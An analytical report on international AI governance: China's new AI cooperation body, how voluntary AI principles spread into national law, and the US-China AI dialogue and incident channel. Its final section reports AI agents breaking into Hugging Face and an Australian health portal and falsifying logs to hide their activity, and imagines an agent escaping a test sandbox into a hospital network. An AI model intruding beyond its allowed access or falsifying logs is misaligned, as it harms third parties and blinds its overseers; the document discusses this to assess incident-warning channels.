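Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. China and 28 other states signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026. No country had publicly announced that it would join before the signing ceremony, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that eight more states signed on 30 and 31 July, which brought the total to the 37 members on SESEC's list. By 9 November, China's foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026).

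China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). The decision published by Beijing Daily (2026) is one sentence long and contains no reservations. The Chinese foreign ministry presented this early approval as proof of sincerity, but it is weak proof because the legislature rarely resists the leadership and the agreement requires China to do little that it did not already want to do.

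Russia's government has also accepted the agreement and told its foreign ministry to notify Beijing, according to the Russian news agency Tatar-inform. The agreement needs three ratifications to enter into force, so one more state could provide the last one once Russia's acceptance takes effect.

### What the founding agreement requires

Magliveras goes through the agreement article by article:

| Article | Subject | Provision |
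|---|---|---|
| 2 | Purposes | Make AI available to all, narrow the gap in access, widen cooperation and address risks together |
| 3 | Functions | Civilian AI only; match supply with demand, build capacity and align rules and standards |
| 7 | Voting | Two-thirds quorum; consensus first, then a two-thirds majority |
| 9 | Money | Annual dues, plus approved contributions from others, including companies |
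| 10 | Membership | Open to all states, subject to the Council's approval |
| 15 | Entry into force | Three ratifications |
| 17 | Withdrawal | Written notice of at least one year; unpaid dues remain payable |

He mentions no duty to report on national AI systems, no review of members' conduct and no right of inspection. A lawyer looking for unusual terms in the agreement would probably have noted any of these. Since the agreement covers only civilian AI, members also have no reason to discuss in WAICO the military systems that rivals fear most.

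All members sit on the Council, which makes the decisions, and a secretariat in Shanghai will carry them out. Magliveras worries that very few states could control the Council at first. If only three had ratified, two would make a quorum. Decisions need two-thirds of the votes cast, so the single vote he calculates would be enough only if the other state abstained. With 29 members, 20 would make a quorum, and if all 20 voted, a decision would need 14 votes, not the 13 he gives. With 38 members, the quorum is 26, and 18 votes could be enough.

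China therefore has no formal veto in the organisation it founded. If consensus fails, the other members could outvote it on the budget, the work programme or the text of a guideline. This would be politically difficult, however, because China is the host and probably one of the largest contributors. China also would not have to follow a guideline it had opposed.

Like other founding treaties, the agreement mostly regulates the relationship between each member and the organisation. If Kenya joined and did not pay its dues, it would breach a legal obligation. But if a Kenyan ministry bought a recruitment system that ignored a WAICO guideline on bias, Kenya would not be in breach unless the agreement gave the Council power to make guidelines that bind members. International organisations have only the powers that states give them, explicitly or by clear implication.

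States can give an organisation much stronger powers, as they did with the World Health Organization. Its assembly can adopt health regulations that bind every member that does not opt out in time, and under the current regulations governments must report certain disease outbreaks within 24 hours. Magliveras thinks WAICO could issue binding principles, but he does not point to an article that would let it do so. A similar duty to report AI incidents would probably need an amendment or a separate agreement.

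A treaty has practical advantages over a summit declaration. It lets the organisation employ staff, sign contracts, own property and continue to exist when the host of the next summit has other priorities.

### Who has joined

SESEC's August list contains 16 countries that it counts as Asian, including Russia, along with 13 African, five Latin American and Caribbean, and three European ones. Its overlap with other groups is uneven:

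- **SCO:** nine of the ten members have joined, all except India.
- **ASEAN:** seven of the eleven members have joined. Singapore, Thailand, the Philippines and Timor-Leste have not.
- **G7:** none of the seven large Western-aligned economies has joined, and neither has any EU member.

India probably stayed out because of its rivalry with China, but the voting rule may also have mattered. India can block a text it dislikes in the SCO, but it could be outvoted in WAICO, which is based in Shanghai. Vietnam, Malaysia and Brunei did join, despite their maritime disputes with China.

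Magliveras expects the EU and similar groups to stay away because they already have mandatory rules on AI. This explanation seems poor, since Vietnam signed the agreement although it already had an AI law, and voluntary guidelines wouldn't stop a member from keeping stricter rules at home. Distrust of China is a more likely reason.

He also reports a suggestion that WAICO grew out of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. In July 2025, BRICS leaders issued a non-binding statement on AI governance that supported a leading role for the UN, respect for sovereignty and better access to AI for developing countries. These ideas are close to WAICO's, but the BRICS members India, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates are not on the August list. India has evidently accepted these principles in BRICS, where it has a veto, but has not accepted China's organisation.

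SESEC reports a Chinese estimate that the 37 members cover nearly half of the world's land and people, but their national populations add up to roughly 3.3 billion, or about 40 per cent of humanity. More than two-fifths of those people live in China, and no other member comes close to China in frontier AI.

This makes WAICO unsuitable for negotiating restraint between rivals. If its members agreed to limit the training of the most powerful systems, the limits would fall almost entirely on China, while American companies could continue. China has pursued talks with Washington separately.

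### A voice for states left out

KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres, at the Shanghai conference, called WAICO a "natural development" of China's 2023 initiative and said that every nation needs a seat at the table. *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), by CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, likewise sees WAICO as strengthening the representation of the Global South, roughly the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

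WAICO's membership partly supports them. Only four of the 37 states, Brazil, China, Indonesia and Kenya, were among the 28 countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. Membership is open to every state, and smaller members can vote on decisions that affect them. But several members already belonged to Western-led bodies. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia are in the Global Partnership on AI, which works with the OECD and is treated by SESEC as WAICO's counterpart. All 37 can also already speak and vote in the UN General Assembly.

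Most WAICO members lack engineers, computing power and money, and WAICO could be more useful in helping to provide these than as a forum for speeches. CISS mentions 5,000 training places for developing countries announced at the conference. If these were split evenly among the 36 members other than China, each would get about 140. That could make a real difference to a ministry in Lesotho or Togo, but hardly any to Indonesia or Pakistan.

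A vote in the Council would also give members little influence over the systems they import. They could ask Chinese developers for safety tests in Swahili or Lao, but the agreement, as Magliveras describes it, gives them no right to the developers' existing test results, which they would need to have more influence.

### A route for Chinese standards and state control

Magliveras calls WAICO a project that one state devised and has so far carried out. Caixin Global (2026), a Chinese business news outlet, describes it as a sign of Beijing's ambition to lead global AI standards and infrastructure. Article 3 gives this view some basis, since it lists aligning technical standards among the organisation's functions. When China proposed the body in 2025, the foreign ministry official Ma Zhaoxu said it would start by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, according to Outlook Business' *What's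 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*.

A guideline can spread without being binding. For example, WAICO might recommend a method for testing medical AI that a Chinese institute drafted and Chinese companies already use. A health ministry with few specialists might adopt it because writing its own would take years. Chinese products would then pass easily, while American and European companies would have to pay for another round of tests. This would give China a commercial advantage, but the rule would not necessarily be a bad one, since the ministry may still be better off than it was with no test.

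World Trade Organization rules could add some pressure, because they generally require governments to base technical regulations on relevant international standards. China might argue that guidelines from a body open to every state count as international standards. Other governments would dispute this argument, and no case has tested it.

Members can resist by voting against a draft or ignoring the result, and many of them also buy American technology and want access to European markets. But two-thirds of the votes are of limited use to governments that cannot judge a technical draft. SESEC leaves open whether the organisation will be pluralistic or will in practice adopt Chinese-led standards, and notes that most members' technological capabilities remain limited. Companies may also contribute funds if the Council approves and the money does not distort WAICO's purposes, so a firm could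 help pay for an organisation that also matches buyers with suppliers.

The agreement gives less support to the fear that WAICO will spread state control. Respect for sovereignty allows a government to censor its chatbots, but governments could already do that, and nothing in the articles Magliveras describes requires Brazil or South Africa to do the same. Most members are also from outside the SCO, whose governments have spent years treating foreign information as a threat.

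Chinese AI products may spread controls on political content abroad more effectively than the agreement does. Chinese law requires public AI services in China to respect the government's limits on political content, and a model trained to meet that requirement may avoid the same subjects when a foreign ministry or school installs it. Under the sovereignty principle, the importing government can demand changes. It would first have to test the model to find out which subjects it avoids, which it could do without WAICO.

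## How voluntary principles become national rules

Voluntary principles can become national rules through what political scientists call norm diffusion, the spread of a standard of conduct from one state or body to the rules and practice of others. A health ministry that cannot write its own guideline, for example, may adopt a foreign one as a national rule. Norm diffusion is the main way a non-binding AI text could affect a country that never promised to follow it. But similar rules in two countries do not prove that either influenced the other, and a government may adopt a rule and never act on it.

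### Four routes

Suppose a country requires companies to label AI-generated images, and a neighbour does the same two years later. The literature on diffusion usually distinguishes four routes by which the rule could have spread:

| Route | Why the neighbour adopts the rule | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | It has seen that labels reduce fraud | Officials studied the results abroad, and governments lose interest when a rule fails elsewhere |
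| Emulation | It wants to look like a modern, responsible state | It copies a prestigious country's wording before any results are in, and enforces it weakly |
| Competition | Its companies would otherwise lose customers or investors | Adoption follows trade links, and exporters lobby for it |
| Pressure | A stronger state, bloc or lender makes it a condition | Adoption follows dependence, and the rule lapses when the condition does |

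The neighbour may also have acted on its own, for instance because fake videos disrupted its elections too. The two laws could then look almost identical because of a common cause rather than diffusion.

Thomas-Colquhoun (2024), in *Authoritarian Diffusion and Cooperation within Regional Organisations*, applies a demanding test under which a researcher must show that the adopting government knew of the earlier rule, weighed its merits and adopted it for that reason. Similar laws can also result from a shared legal tradition, similar domestic problems or the arrival of the same technology. Researchers who study only laws they already know to be similar miss the cases in which governments could easily have copied each other but did not. Drafting records and interviews with officials would be the best evidence, but studies of AI rules seldom have either.

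### From campaign to habit

Finnemore and Sikkink's *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998) divides the life of a norm into three stages. First, the norm emerges when campaigners and sympathetic governments try to persuade others to adopt it. If enough states do, many more quickly follow in a "cascade", often for the sake of their reputation. Finally, officials and professionals internalise the norm, following it as routine and no longer arguing about it.

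Finnemore and Sikkink put the tipping point for a norm's spread at roughly a third of all states. About sixty governments supported a ban on anti-personnel mines by May 1997, and more than 120 signed the treaty that December. But some states matter more than others because the norm can't achieve its purpose without them. For limits on frontier AI, these are clearly the United States and China. A hundred other governments could endorse a limit on training without setting off a cascade that reaches either of them.

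Amitav Acharya's *How Ideas Spread* (2004) argues that local officials and experts adapt foreign norms, dropping whatever clashes with existing beliefs and linking the rest to local traditions. His cases come from ASEAN in the 1990s. Its members accepted the idea, developed partly in Cold War Europe, that rivals should discuss security together, and built the ASEAN Regional Forum around their own habits of informal consultation. In 1998 Thailand proposed "flexible engagement", which would have let members openly discuss one another's domestic problems when these affected their neighbours. Most members rejected it as a breach of non-interference.

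If Acharya is right, a government will accept "trustworthy AI" more readily when someone at home can present it as an old national value, and it will first drop any clause that lets outsiders monitor what happens inside the country.

### The OECD principles, from recommendation to statute

The OECD adopted its AI Principles in May 2019. They call for AI that benefits people and the planet, respects human rights and fairness, is transparent and safe, and has someone accountable for it. Golpayegani and colleagues describe the recommendation containing the principles as the first intergovernmental document on AI, and say that all 38 OECD members and eight other countries adhere to it. China and Russia do not belong to the OECD and had no part in adopting the recommendation.

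The text reached them within weeks through the G20, a group of large economies to which both belong. In June 2019 G20 ministers meeting in Tsukuba, Japan, issued AI principles taken from the OECD's. The ministers supported the five principles but only took note of the accompanying recommendations on national policy. Later that month the G20 leaders, including Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin, welcomed the principles at their Osaka summit and described them as non-binding.

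The clearest trace of the OECD's work in binding law is its definition of an AI system:

| Text | Objectives the system pursues | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| OECD recommendation, 2019 | "human-defined objectives" | Predictions, recommendations or decisions |
| US National AI Initiative Act, 2020 | "human-defined objectives" | Predictions, recommendations or decisions |
| OECD revision, November 2023 | "explicit or implicit objectives" | The same, plus content |
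| EU AI Act, 2024 | "explicit or implicit objectives" | The same, plus content |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | "explicit or implicit objectives" | The same, plus content |

The similarity between the OECD and EU definitions is unusually good evidence of diffusion. The wording is too close for coincidence, and the EU act's preamble states that its definition should align closely with the work of international organisations. But influence may have gone both ways, because the OECD finished revising its definition a month before EU negotiators reached political agreement on the act.

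A shared definition is also among the easiest things to spread, because it solves a coordination problem without obliging anyone to give up a technology. The EU AI Act's bans, testing duties and fines go far beyond the OECD principles.

The principles' influence on national rules is much harder to trace in China. A group of Beijing research institutes published its own AI principles on 25 May 2019, three days after the OECD, and a government-appointed committee issued eight more on 17 June, about a week after the Tsukuba meeting. Both sets also mention fairness, privacy, safety and responsibility. The two groups hardly had time to copy the G20, and it is more likely that Chinese experts had been following the same international debate for years. China's binding rules have since dealt with particular services, such as recommendation algorithms and chatbots, and are not based on the OECD's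 definition. China's presence in Osaka shows that it had no objection to the principles, but it is poor evidence that they changed Chinese law.

### Human oversight in Southeast Asia

*Emerging Ethical AI Governance in Southeast Asia through Global and Regional Frameworks* (Smerchuar, 2026) examines how voluntary principles reach national policy through ASEAN. It compares policy documents from Singapore, Vietnam, Indonesia and Thailand on seven principles, including transparency, privacy and human oversight. All four countries had taken up the main principles, but they stated them more often than they set up offices or procedures to apply them. The study rated human oversight "strong" in Singapore, "moderate" in Vietnam, and "emerging" in Indonesia and Thailand.

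Smerchuar concludes that global principles passed from UNESCO and the OECD through ASEAN's 2024 Guide into national policies, where governments adapted them. Indonesia, for example, ties AI ethics to Pancasila, the state's five founding principles. That fits Acharya's account well.

The evidence for the rest of the chain is weaker. The study took its seven principles from the UNESCO, OECD and ASEAN texts, so it would count a national document that mentions fairness as a match even if its drafters had not used those texts. It relied on documents, without interviews, and did not test rival explanations. The dates are a bigger problem, because the Guide appeared in February 2024, after Indonesia (2020), Vietnam (2021) and Thailand (2022) had published their national AI strategies and Singapore had published its second (December 2023). The Guide could have influenced later revisions and guidelines,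 but not those strategies.

The idea of matching human oversight to risk seems to have reached ASEAN from Singapore before ASEAN passed it on to its member states. The 2020 second edition of Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework already took this approach, with the same three degrees of human involvement that ASEAN's Guide later used. Singapore had a finished framework, and the other members accepted it as the regional text.

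The principle then became a legal duty in Vietnam, whose AI law of December 2025 requires that people be able to supervise high-risk systems and intervene in them. Vietnam had endorsed ASEAN's Guide less than two years earlier, so the Guide may have influenced the law. But the EU AI Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and the Vietnamese law resembles it more closely than it does the Guide. Both laws sort systems into legal risk classes and impose duties on the companies that supply them. Vietnam may have learned from the European law, copied it for its prestige, or wanted Vietnamese exporters to meet European rules. The finished law doesn't show which, but the ministry's drafting papers might.

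### Twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer

A broader study, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), covers nineteen countries and the EU, all outside the two leading AI powers. The researchers found 101 qualifying official texts on general-purpose AI, meaning models that can perform many different tasks. From these they extracted 382 provisions on four subjects: assessing large-scale risks, testing, prohibitions and their monitoring, and reporting serious incidents. They used language models to help with much of the extraction, and a researcher checked every record. Outside experts reviewed the findings for each jurisdiction.

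| Kind of provision | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation from a body without enforcement powers | 126 | 33% |
| Requirement | 94 | 25% |
| Prohibitory wording, such as "shall not" | 64 | 17% |
| Recommendation from a body with enforcement powers | 55 | 14% |
| Standing task for an institution | 27 | 7% |
| Reporting duty or permission | 16 | 4% |

Most of the requirements are not legally binding, which makes them weaker than they look. Only 85 of the 382 provisions (22 per cent) are in binding law, and the EU and Brazil account for more than half of those. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no binding provision of their own.

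Governments also define general-purpose AI less often in binding texts, where a definition would have the most effect. Only five of the twenty binding texts contain one, compared with nearly half of the other texts. South Korea and the EU both use computing power to identify the most dangerous models. The EU presumes that a model carries systemic risk once its training exceeds 10²⁵ operations, though the company can contest this. Korea's threshold is ten times higher, and a model must also meet two other conditions. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore face the stricter European duties but fall outside the Korean class. Korea's threshold matches the one in California's law on frontier developers, so Korea may not have drawn only on the EU's rules.

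Copying a prestigious law can also fail when the copy has no local champions, in Acharya's terms. Two Chilean experts told Schwab and colleagues that they did not expect their country's AI bill to advance in its present form. One said that the government's revised text was closely modelled on the EU act and that universities, companies and civil society had all opposed it at public hearings.

The study's interviews and expert reviews also suggest that a non-binding text changes conduct when the body issuing it already has influence over those who receive it. In Chile, the consumer agency recommended that companies disclose their use of AI. Industry resisted at first, but chatbots on Chilean shopping sites now identify themselves, according to one expert. In Japan, companies understand guidance from a ministry to mean "obey". In the United Arab Emirates, a bank that ignores the central bank's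 AI guidance risks its licence. No such relationship exists between Washington and Beijing, so an American laboratory will not feel the same pressure to follow a Chinese guideline.

Schwab and colleagues chose their jurisdictions deliberately, so the percentages do not describe the world. They built their categories partly from EU, OECD and G7 texts, which favours the EU. They recorded requirements but not whether anyone complies with them. According to the summary, only the EU imposes a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models, but the detailed findings include a similar duty in Korea. Most importantly for rival states, the study leaves out the United States and China and does not cover defence.

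### How internet controls spread

Diffusion can be harmful. Thomas-Colquhoun collected 100 internet laws from eight members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO), excluding Iran, which had only just joined. The study sorts their provisions by what they let the state control (access, content, data or infrastructure), arranges them by date, and looks for contacts through which a later adopter could have learned of an earlier law.

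The strongest link to national rules was the phrase "three evils", meaning terrorism, separatism and extremism. The phrase appeared in the convention that the founders signed in 2001, and members later used it to justify restrictions on what people could read and publish online. Parties had ratified that convention, so this is mainly evidence about how a binding treaty influences national rules.

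Joint exercises are a better example of voluntary cooperation. At a drill in the Chinese city of Xiamen in 2015, officials from member states practised finding posts that incited terrorism and identifying the users behind them. China hosted further drills in 2017 and 2019, and a Chinese forensics company supplied technology with training in the members' languages. Thomas-Colquhoun argues that these methods work only if companies have to keep user data and verify identities, which gave governments a reason to pass similar laws. Some members apparently changed their surveillance rules after the exercises, though they had no duty to do so.

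The findings are less clear for other controls. Domestic security worries were a better explanation than the SCO for state control of network infrastructure and of where companies must store data, although governments defended these controls with the SCO's language about sovereignty. Identical wording is not always evidence of the SCO's influence either. An article in Tajikistan's 2003 extremism law reappears word for word in Kyrgyzstan's 2005 law, but both countries are former Soviet republics and could have copied Russia's 2002 law.

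Thomas-Colquhoun had no access to policymakers, used machine translation for some laws and ran no statistical tests. Of the 100 laws, 32 came from Russia and six each from Kyrgyzstan and India. The study therefore makes some of the drills' effects plausible but does not prove them. The mechanism is still relevant when governments offer each other AI training, because a course on detecting harmful content can improve safety in one country and strengthen censorship in another.

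### Standards, company reports and joint tests

Voluntary principles often spread through technical work that attracts little political attention. The main international body for AI standards is a joint committee of ISO and the IEC. The American standards institute runs its secretariat, and the committee held its first meeting in Beijing in 2018. American and Chinese experts both take part. National bodies can approve a draft by a two-thirds majority, provided that no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative, so one rival alone cannot veto it.

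These standards are voluntary until a law or contract refers to them. The committee's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), sets out how organisations should manage their AI systems, such as by assigning responsibilities and reviewing risks. A government could make certification a condition of sale for suppliers, but the standard does not limit a model's capabilities.

Under the EU AI Act, a company that follows an officially recognised European standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding legal duty. Schwab and colleagues found that no such standard yet existed for general-purpose models. The EU's code of practice for these models can help a company demonstrate compliance, but it does not create the same presumption and binds only the companies that signed it.

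The Hiroshima Process works through companies' own reports. The G7 launched it under Japan's presidency in 2023 and agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting framework in which companies answer a common questionnaire about how they identify risks, test models, protect them from theft and handle incidents. The answers are public, so customers and regulators can compare them, and others can later hold a company to its claim that it tests for a danger. But no inspector confirms the answers. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions in the middle-power study belong to the Process's group of supporting countries. China belongs to neither that group nor the G7.

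Government institutes that test AI launched a network in San Francisco in November 2024, since renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its first members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not among them. In February 2025 Chinese institutions presented their own association as a counterpart, which gives foreign institutes a point of contact but does not include China in the network's joint tests.

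In a joint test, several institutes run the same model on the same tasks and compare results. If two get different scores, they can check whether the translation, the settings or the marking caused the difference, and then agree on a better procedure. That procedure may later enter national guidance. Chinese and American testers could do this with a published model without entering each other's laboratories, though they would learn nothing about unpublished ones.

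The institutes also have little power to act on what they find. In the middle-power study, eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on the results. Britain's institute has no statutory mandate and tests the models that companies choose to submit. Joint testing can therefore spread a way of measuring danger well before any government has a rule on how much danger to allow.

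### What spreads and what does not

Rival states can adopt similar AI rules, as China and the EU have done with labels on AI-generated content. The European Commission proposed a disclosure rule for deepfakes in 2021, China's binding rule took effect in January 2023, and the EU adopted its own in 2024. Chinese officials may have read the European draft, or both sides may have reacted to the same fake videos. Either way, a labelling rule protects a country's own public even if its rivals don't adopt one, and it gives away no military advantage.

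Limits on dangerous capabilities have not spread in the same way. Of the 127 prohibitions that Schwab and colleagues found, 90 forbid a use of AI, 13 a harmful outcome and only 24 a capability. Most concern manipulation, children's safety or human rights, where older laws already banned the underlying conduct. Only one covers help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none covers offensive cyber capabilities, though campaigners for international "red lines" consider these dangers among the most urgent. No prohibition sets a capability threshold at which it takes effect, and 56 per cent do not mention how anyone would detect a breach.

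This pattern fits the view that consumer rules spread more easily than strategic restraint, but cannot confirm it. None of the twenty jurisdictions hosts a frontier developer, so they would have given up little by banning the development of the most dangerous models. Any secret military limits would also be missing from the data.

Voluntary principles are probably more likely to become national rules when they cover matters such as labelling than when they ask rival states to limit their own power. Governments can learn from a labelling rule by watching its effects, but they cannot easily see whether a rival's restraint is real. Competition for customers can push companies towards the rules of the strictest large market, at least when separate versions would be expensive, whereas competition for power gives states a reason to avoid limits, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Pressure works on governments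 that depend on another country's market or money, and neither the United States nor China depends on the other enough to accept a limit it considers dangerous. Rivals may still emulate each other, but this is most likely to produce statements of principle without real restraint.

The clearest exception so far is human control over the use of nuclear weapons. The United States had stated that policy before Biden and Xi affirmed it together in 2024, so a norm of restraint passed between rivals, at least in stated policy. It probably helped that neither leader wanted to hand that decision to a machine. This would be a remarkable case of diffusion if China had given up a plan to do so, but no public evidence shows that it had such a plan.

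## The AI dialogue and incident channel between the United States and China

Biden and Xi's 2024 statement on nuclear weapons is still the clearest promise about AI that the American and Chinese governments have both published. Since then, AI agents, which carry out tasks on computers with little supervision, have broken into outside networks without permission. If an American agent did this to a Chinese network, Beijing could easily mistake it for an attack. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up an incident channel, a standing line for warning each other of serious events involving an AI system.

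### From Geneva to the Washington summit

Biden and Xi agreed in California in November 2023 that their governments should discuss the risks of advanced AI. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on technology. Each side published its own account of the meeting, and they issued no joint statement.

The leaders went further in Lima that November. According to the White House, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and China's account included the same point. The promise is unverified, and it covers only the final decision, so a president could keep it and still order a launch because an AI system had wrongly reported incoming missiles.

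Fudan University (2026) credits Donald Trump's May 2026 summit in Beijing with bringing AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue. The specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were less sure what the newly announced consultation channels would achieve.

The concrete proposal came on 20 September, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan. *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) describes it as a way to flag AI incidents that threaten national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks left out export controls on chips. Leaving them out probably made agreement easier, because neither side had to give way on chips.

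Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September, and both governments announced the result in separate statements. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes them both:

| | White House, 25 September | Chinese government, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| **Dialogue** | The two countries "established" a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | The two sides agreed "on the establishment of" an "AI Dialogue" |
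| **Next exchange** | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| **Channel** | Agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agreed to establish one for "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the term. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, and it kept writing "AI". The wording is harmless for now, but researchers normally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, so an official who wanted to avoid reporting an accident could argue that the system involved was not a superintelligence.

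The two governments also seem to count their meetings differently. The phrase "next exchange" implies an earlier one, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes talks on AI during the trade consultations before the summit. But Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* calls the November talks inaugural. According to the same article, Bessent wanted future discussions to cover agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. China's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, repeated that the UN should have the central role in AI governance.

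The leaders also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026) reports that Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the two countries would also jointly prevent the misuse of AI. None of these commitments is legally binding.

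### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again for about an hour on 19 November, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that they had reached an agreement on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes two versions of the agreement. In the first, humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". In the second, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

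If a general approves an air campaign and software then picks each target, that would satisfy the second version, because a human was involved in the launch. It would violate the first if choosing a target is a military decision. The second version requires very little, since commanders already decide whether to launch major operations. The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons had also dropped weak wording of this kind, replacing it with "control".

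The Chinese account differs again. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". This covers all AI, military or not, but Xinhua presents it as Xi's appeal and does not report that Trump accepted it. The only agreement it lists is to draw up an "action plan" for the relationship as a whole. Xi had already made the same appeal about AI in Washington in September, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*.

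Trump told APEC leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and would not let anyone "control or stifle" it, according to The Daily Jagran (2026). He also said that AI had some bad elements and needed careful watching. The speech gave Chinese officials little reason to expect him to sign a limit on the two countries' military use of AI, although he could accept one and still reject global rules for companies.

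No written statement released after the talks included the military agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Bessent may have described a friendly exchange as an agreement, or Beijing may have agreed in private and preferred not to publish a promise about its armed forces. The public evidence fits both explanations. If a Chinese commander later handed a decision to a machine, Beijing could deny having promised anything. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the two sides need to define which decisions humans must make, because commanders under pressure could otherwise come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

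It is also unclear whether the dialogue has met. On 10 November Bessent said the dialogue would move forward in Shenzhen and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither Xinhua's account of the summit nor the Reuters report on Bessent's interview mentions a session of the dialogue or an exchange of testing methods. Officials may have met without announcing it. If they did not meet, they missed the only deadline in the September statements.

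Trump and Xi's next chance to make progress on AI is the G20 summit in Florida on 14 and 15 December, where they are expected to hold their fourth meeting since May, according to Dnews' *Ο Τραμπ δεν αναμένει τον Πούτιν στη Σύνοδο των G20 στη Φλόριντα*. The summit had not taken place as of early December, and it may add little on AI. The United States cut back the G20's agenda months ago and treated the summit partly as a backdrop for a Trump-Xi meeting, according to Patrick (2026) in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*. The two countries' trade truce, which expires on 10 January (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*), is likely to take up much of the leaders' time.

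### An agent in a hospital network

The channel was not yet operational in mid-November, and senior officials were still contacting each other directly, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), which cites Reuters. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements do not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

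Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital, as he told VOA. Suppose an American company is testing how well its agents can hack, in what it believes is a sealed environment. One agent finds a way onto the internet, enters the network of a hospital in Chengdu and locks the staff out. The hospital postpones operations. A useful warning would have to pass through six steps:

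| Step | What should happen | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Detection** | The company notices that an agent has escaped | The agent has falsified its logs |
| **Domestic report** | The company tells the US government | The law allows it to wait, or its lawyers advise it to |
| **Threshold** | Officials decide that the event is serious enough to report | They do not know that a hospital is affected |
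| **Warning** | A named office sends a message to Beijing | Nobody on duty has the authority to send it |
| **Authentication** | The Chinese office checks the message | The message is genuine, but nobody can prove that the intrusion was an accident |
| **Response** | Chinese officials reply and help the hospital shut the agent out | They wait for instructions, or retaliate |

A chain of six fairly reliable steps can still be unreliable. If each step works 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain works only about 53 per cent of the time (0.9⁶). For the chain to work 80 per cent of the time, each step must work about 96 per cent of the time.

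The first step has already failed in practice. In July 2026 nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in late August, the company did not conclude that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, at least four days after Hugging Face knew about the attack.

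The same delay would be dangerous in the hospital case. Chinese investigators might trace the intrusion to an American server within a day and ask Washington about it. Washington would ask the company, which would say in good faith that it knew of no such incident, and Washington would pass on the denial. When the company discovered the truth a week later, Beijing would have good reason to think the first answer had been a lie. Answering "we do not know yet" would be safer than a denial, but an official accused of attacking a hospital may find that hard to say.

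A second incident is closer to the Chengdu case because it crossed a border. Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached its Medicare portal, a government site for health data. OpenAI's acknowledgement that its agents had hacked into websites, including the Australian portal, also came after the event. Australia and the United States are allies, so their officials had many other ways to find out what happened and little reason to suspect an attack. The same delay between Washington and Beijing would leave much more room for suspicion.

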